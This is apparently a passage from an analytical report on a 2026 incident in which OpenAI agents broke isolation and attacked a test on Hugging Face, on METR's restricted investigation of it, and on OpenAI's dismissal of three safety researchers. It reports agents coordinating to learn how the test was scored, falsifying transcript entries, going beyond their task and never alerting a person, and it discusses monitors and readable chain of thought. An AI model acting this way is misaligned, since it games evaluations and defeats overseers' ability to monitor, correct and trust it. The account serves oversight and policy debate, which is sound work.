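At first, OpenAI provided only about 285 of the transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked this set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and invited the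 investigators back to see a much fuller set. The final set covered a little over 90 per cent. Someone who had received only the original transcripts in a leak would probably have been unable to tell how much was missing.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and added a question about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement ruled out other questions, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

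METR had argued for a broader inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It said outsiders should trace such behaviour back to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

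OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and nearly everything the investigators had learned was non-public. The company limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private version had more than 100. They rewrote several drafts in response to the company's comments, changing emphasis and tone as well as making corrections.

In return, METR could describe the terms of its access. It stated at the top that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier study of four developers, included a similar statement. Such a statement is useful because readers can learn from it whether the redactions matter without seeing what was removed. The terms were also better than in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's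 GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement and the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post.

### What the outside report added

OpenAI had already discussed the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. It published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims.

The investigators gave the public an independent account of the incident's size. Roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. The investigators found at most six that had considered alerting a person, and none that had done so.

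About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The system under investigation had therefore altered some of the evidence about itself, whereas in the nuclear disputes the records were falsified by people, such as the contractors' staff at Zimmer.

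The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found mistakes and overly charitable readings of the agents in the model's analysis, and admitted that it might not have noticed deliberate falsehoods. The main findings rest partly on messages and excerpts that people read themselves, but the counts deserve some caution.

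OpenAI's own account covered a longer period. At Black Hat, the company had said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Both subjects were outside METR's remit, so the public had only OpenAI's account of them.

In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked. The complaint about the terms is fair, but OpenAI went well beyond the two days it first offered.

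### The three researchers and the leak inquiry

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on the chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it reasons through a problem. They argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read these notes. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and three of its rivals. The Hugging Face investigation depended on chain-of-thought evidence.

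Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

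OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the investigation, so he was also dealing with Greenblatt. They used the company's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about an industry race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI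 called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

### Two accounts of why they lost their jobs

In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not say what the information was or how they had mishandled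 it, because it generally kept employment matters private.

The researchers denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They said that they had never received a written explanation, and that the real reason was their work on safety. The reasons they said OpenAI had given them were not all the same:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reported | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
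|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had never shared the company's intellectual property | The dismissals were not about speaking out |
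| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. A news story appeared to reveal something about the design of its most valuable model, and some of its staff had been exchanging messages with an outsider who was interested in that subject. The company could not recover those messages. It had also tolerated much open criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

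The case for a pretext is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of monitoring and outside scrutiny on the same day, without giving any of them a written reason. One of them had recently argued with colleagues about how much METR should see. OpenAI's comment on Wang is also puzzling, because if her access to the email was not the problem, the company has not yet explained what was.

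The Signal chats are weak evidence for either side because the messages no longer exist and cannot show whether anyone sent a secret. Greenblatt denied being the source of any confidential information in The Information's story, and other people must have known about Astra's design. But OpenAI's case does not depend on proving that the three caused that leak, because they might have broken its rules in some other way.

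Balesni later raised another possibility, saying that part of him wished the explanation was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Security staff looking hard for a leak might have treated ordinary contact with an auditor as suspicious. That would not be a pretext, but it would be just as likely to frighten other employees.

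To choose between these accounts, an outsider would need the company's written policies, the findings of its inquiry and any surviving messages. Knowing who made the decision, and what they thought of the researchers' campaigning, would also help. A legal claim could force OpenAI to produce some of this. When OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, he could say which document he had shared, so people could argue about whether it was harmless. In the 2026 case, nobody has publicly identified the information in dispute.

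### The letter and the responses to it

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* also lists the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council as recipients. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

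OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi pointed out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The letter also contained a more practical request, that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This request would be a better test of whether OpenAI meant what it said, because the company would have to publish or circulate a rule that people could hold it to.

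Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked what OpenAI was hiding after the first news of the dismissals, Common Dreams reported. On 29 October he and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reported that they asked for answers to eleven sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also wanted OpenAI to promise not to punish staff who shared safety information.

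The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the term does not fit either side's account very well. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling information, and they say they gave no company secrets to outsiders. If the three are right, they were closer to authorised collaborators whose employer changed its mind about them.

More important for safety, the lawmakers' letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

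METR's agreement had excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so its investigators could not have pursued these warnings even if told of them. The public learned of the warnings from a newspaper. The lawmakers were repeating a press account, and someone still needs to question the employees and executives about it. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. This makes the employees' reported complaint more plausible, though monitors can more easily catch an attack their designers already know about.

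OpenAI did not have to answer the letter, but House committees could subpoena the same information once Democrats take control of the chamber in January 2027.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. In its statement of 9 October, the company said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Later that month it announced that it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The announcement is some evidence that OpenAI had not broken with METR, although the pilot may have begun before the dismissals. By the time of the announcement, METR had hired Greenblatt, whom, according to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators had named as the suspected leaker.

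### Access by agreement as a substitute for leaks

Leaked documents usually come without context, and the recipient may not know what is missing. Investigators who work inside a company can ask how it chose the records it shared, request more and talk to the people who made them. The Hugging Face investigators could do all of this. If evaluators could routinely work this way, employees would have less reason to leak.

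But OpenAI kept control of the arrangement. It set the dates, could refuse questions, and decided what METR could publish. It could also have ended the investigation after the first two days by not inviting METR back. The investigators would then have had to publish what they had and warn that it was incomplete.

METR wrote that it relied on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. It said these worries influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The Union of Concerned Scientists did not face this pressure in 1972, because it did not need an invitation from the Atomic Energy Commission to take part in the next hearing.

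Evaluators can still speak out to some extent. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last, but said these were personal views. Greenblatt had campaigned against less readable models before he joined the investigation. But KJZZ reported that METR declined to comment on the dismissals, even though one of the people dismissed had been its main contact. An evaluator that publicly took the researchers' side, or asked a regulator to stop a particular model, would risk its access. It is therefore badly placed to bring a challenge itself, though it can supply evidence to someone who does.

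OpenAI has good reasons to control some of this information. A model's design may be worth a great deal to a rival, and METR also works with Anthropic, Google and Meta. Records of a successful attack may contain methods that other people could copy. A company also can't let each employee, even a well-meaning one, decide privately which secrets are safe to share. These reasons justify keeping designs and attack methods out of a published report. They are much less convincing as reasons to stop investigators from asking whether the safeguards worked, because METR could have examined that in private and OpenAI could have redacted the sensitive details.

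Deciding what staff may share with outside evaluators is hardest for model designs. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, equipment and internal systems. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories that included model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Such a rule at least makes clear to staff what they may share. But the three OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures that might make a model's reasoning unreadable, and an evaluator who is not allowed to ask about the architecture will struggle to judge that danger before the model is built.

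Under the protective order at Black Fox, the intervenors' lawyers saw much less of General Electric's material than METR saw of OpenAI's, and they could not publish it. But the company could not exclude them for openly trying to stop the plant. If they thought the extracts left something out, they could go to the licensing board, which could also question witnesses about the material before deciding on a licence. METR had no one to appeal to when OpenAI ruled out a question, and OpenAI did not need anyone's approval to carry on after reading the report.

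Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. At Oak Ridge in 1971, the visitors learned as much from conversations with scientists who had doubts as from the documents they took home. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could miss the important problem if nobody there dared to mention it. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside organisations, and Wang feared that staff would not tell auditors "what's really going on". California's whistleblower law does not protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside researcher, so staff who want to speak to METR have to rely on their employer's permission. OpenAI could reassure them by giving that permission in writing and listing the subjects they may discuss and the channels they may use.
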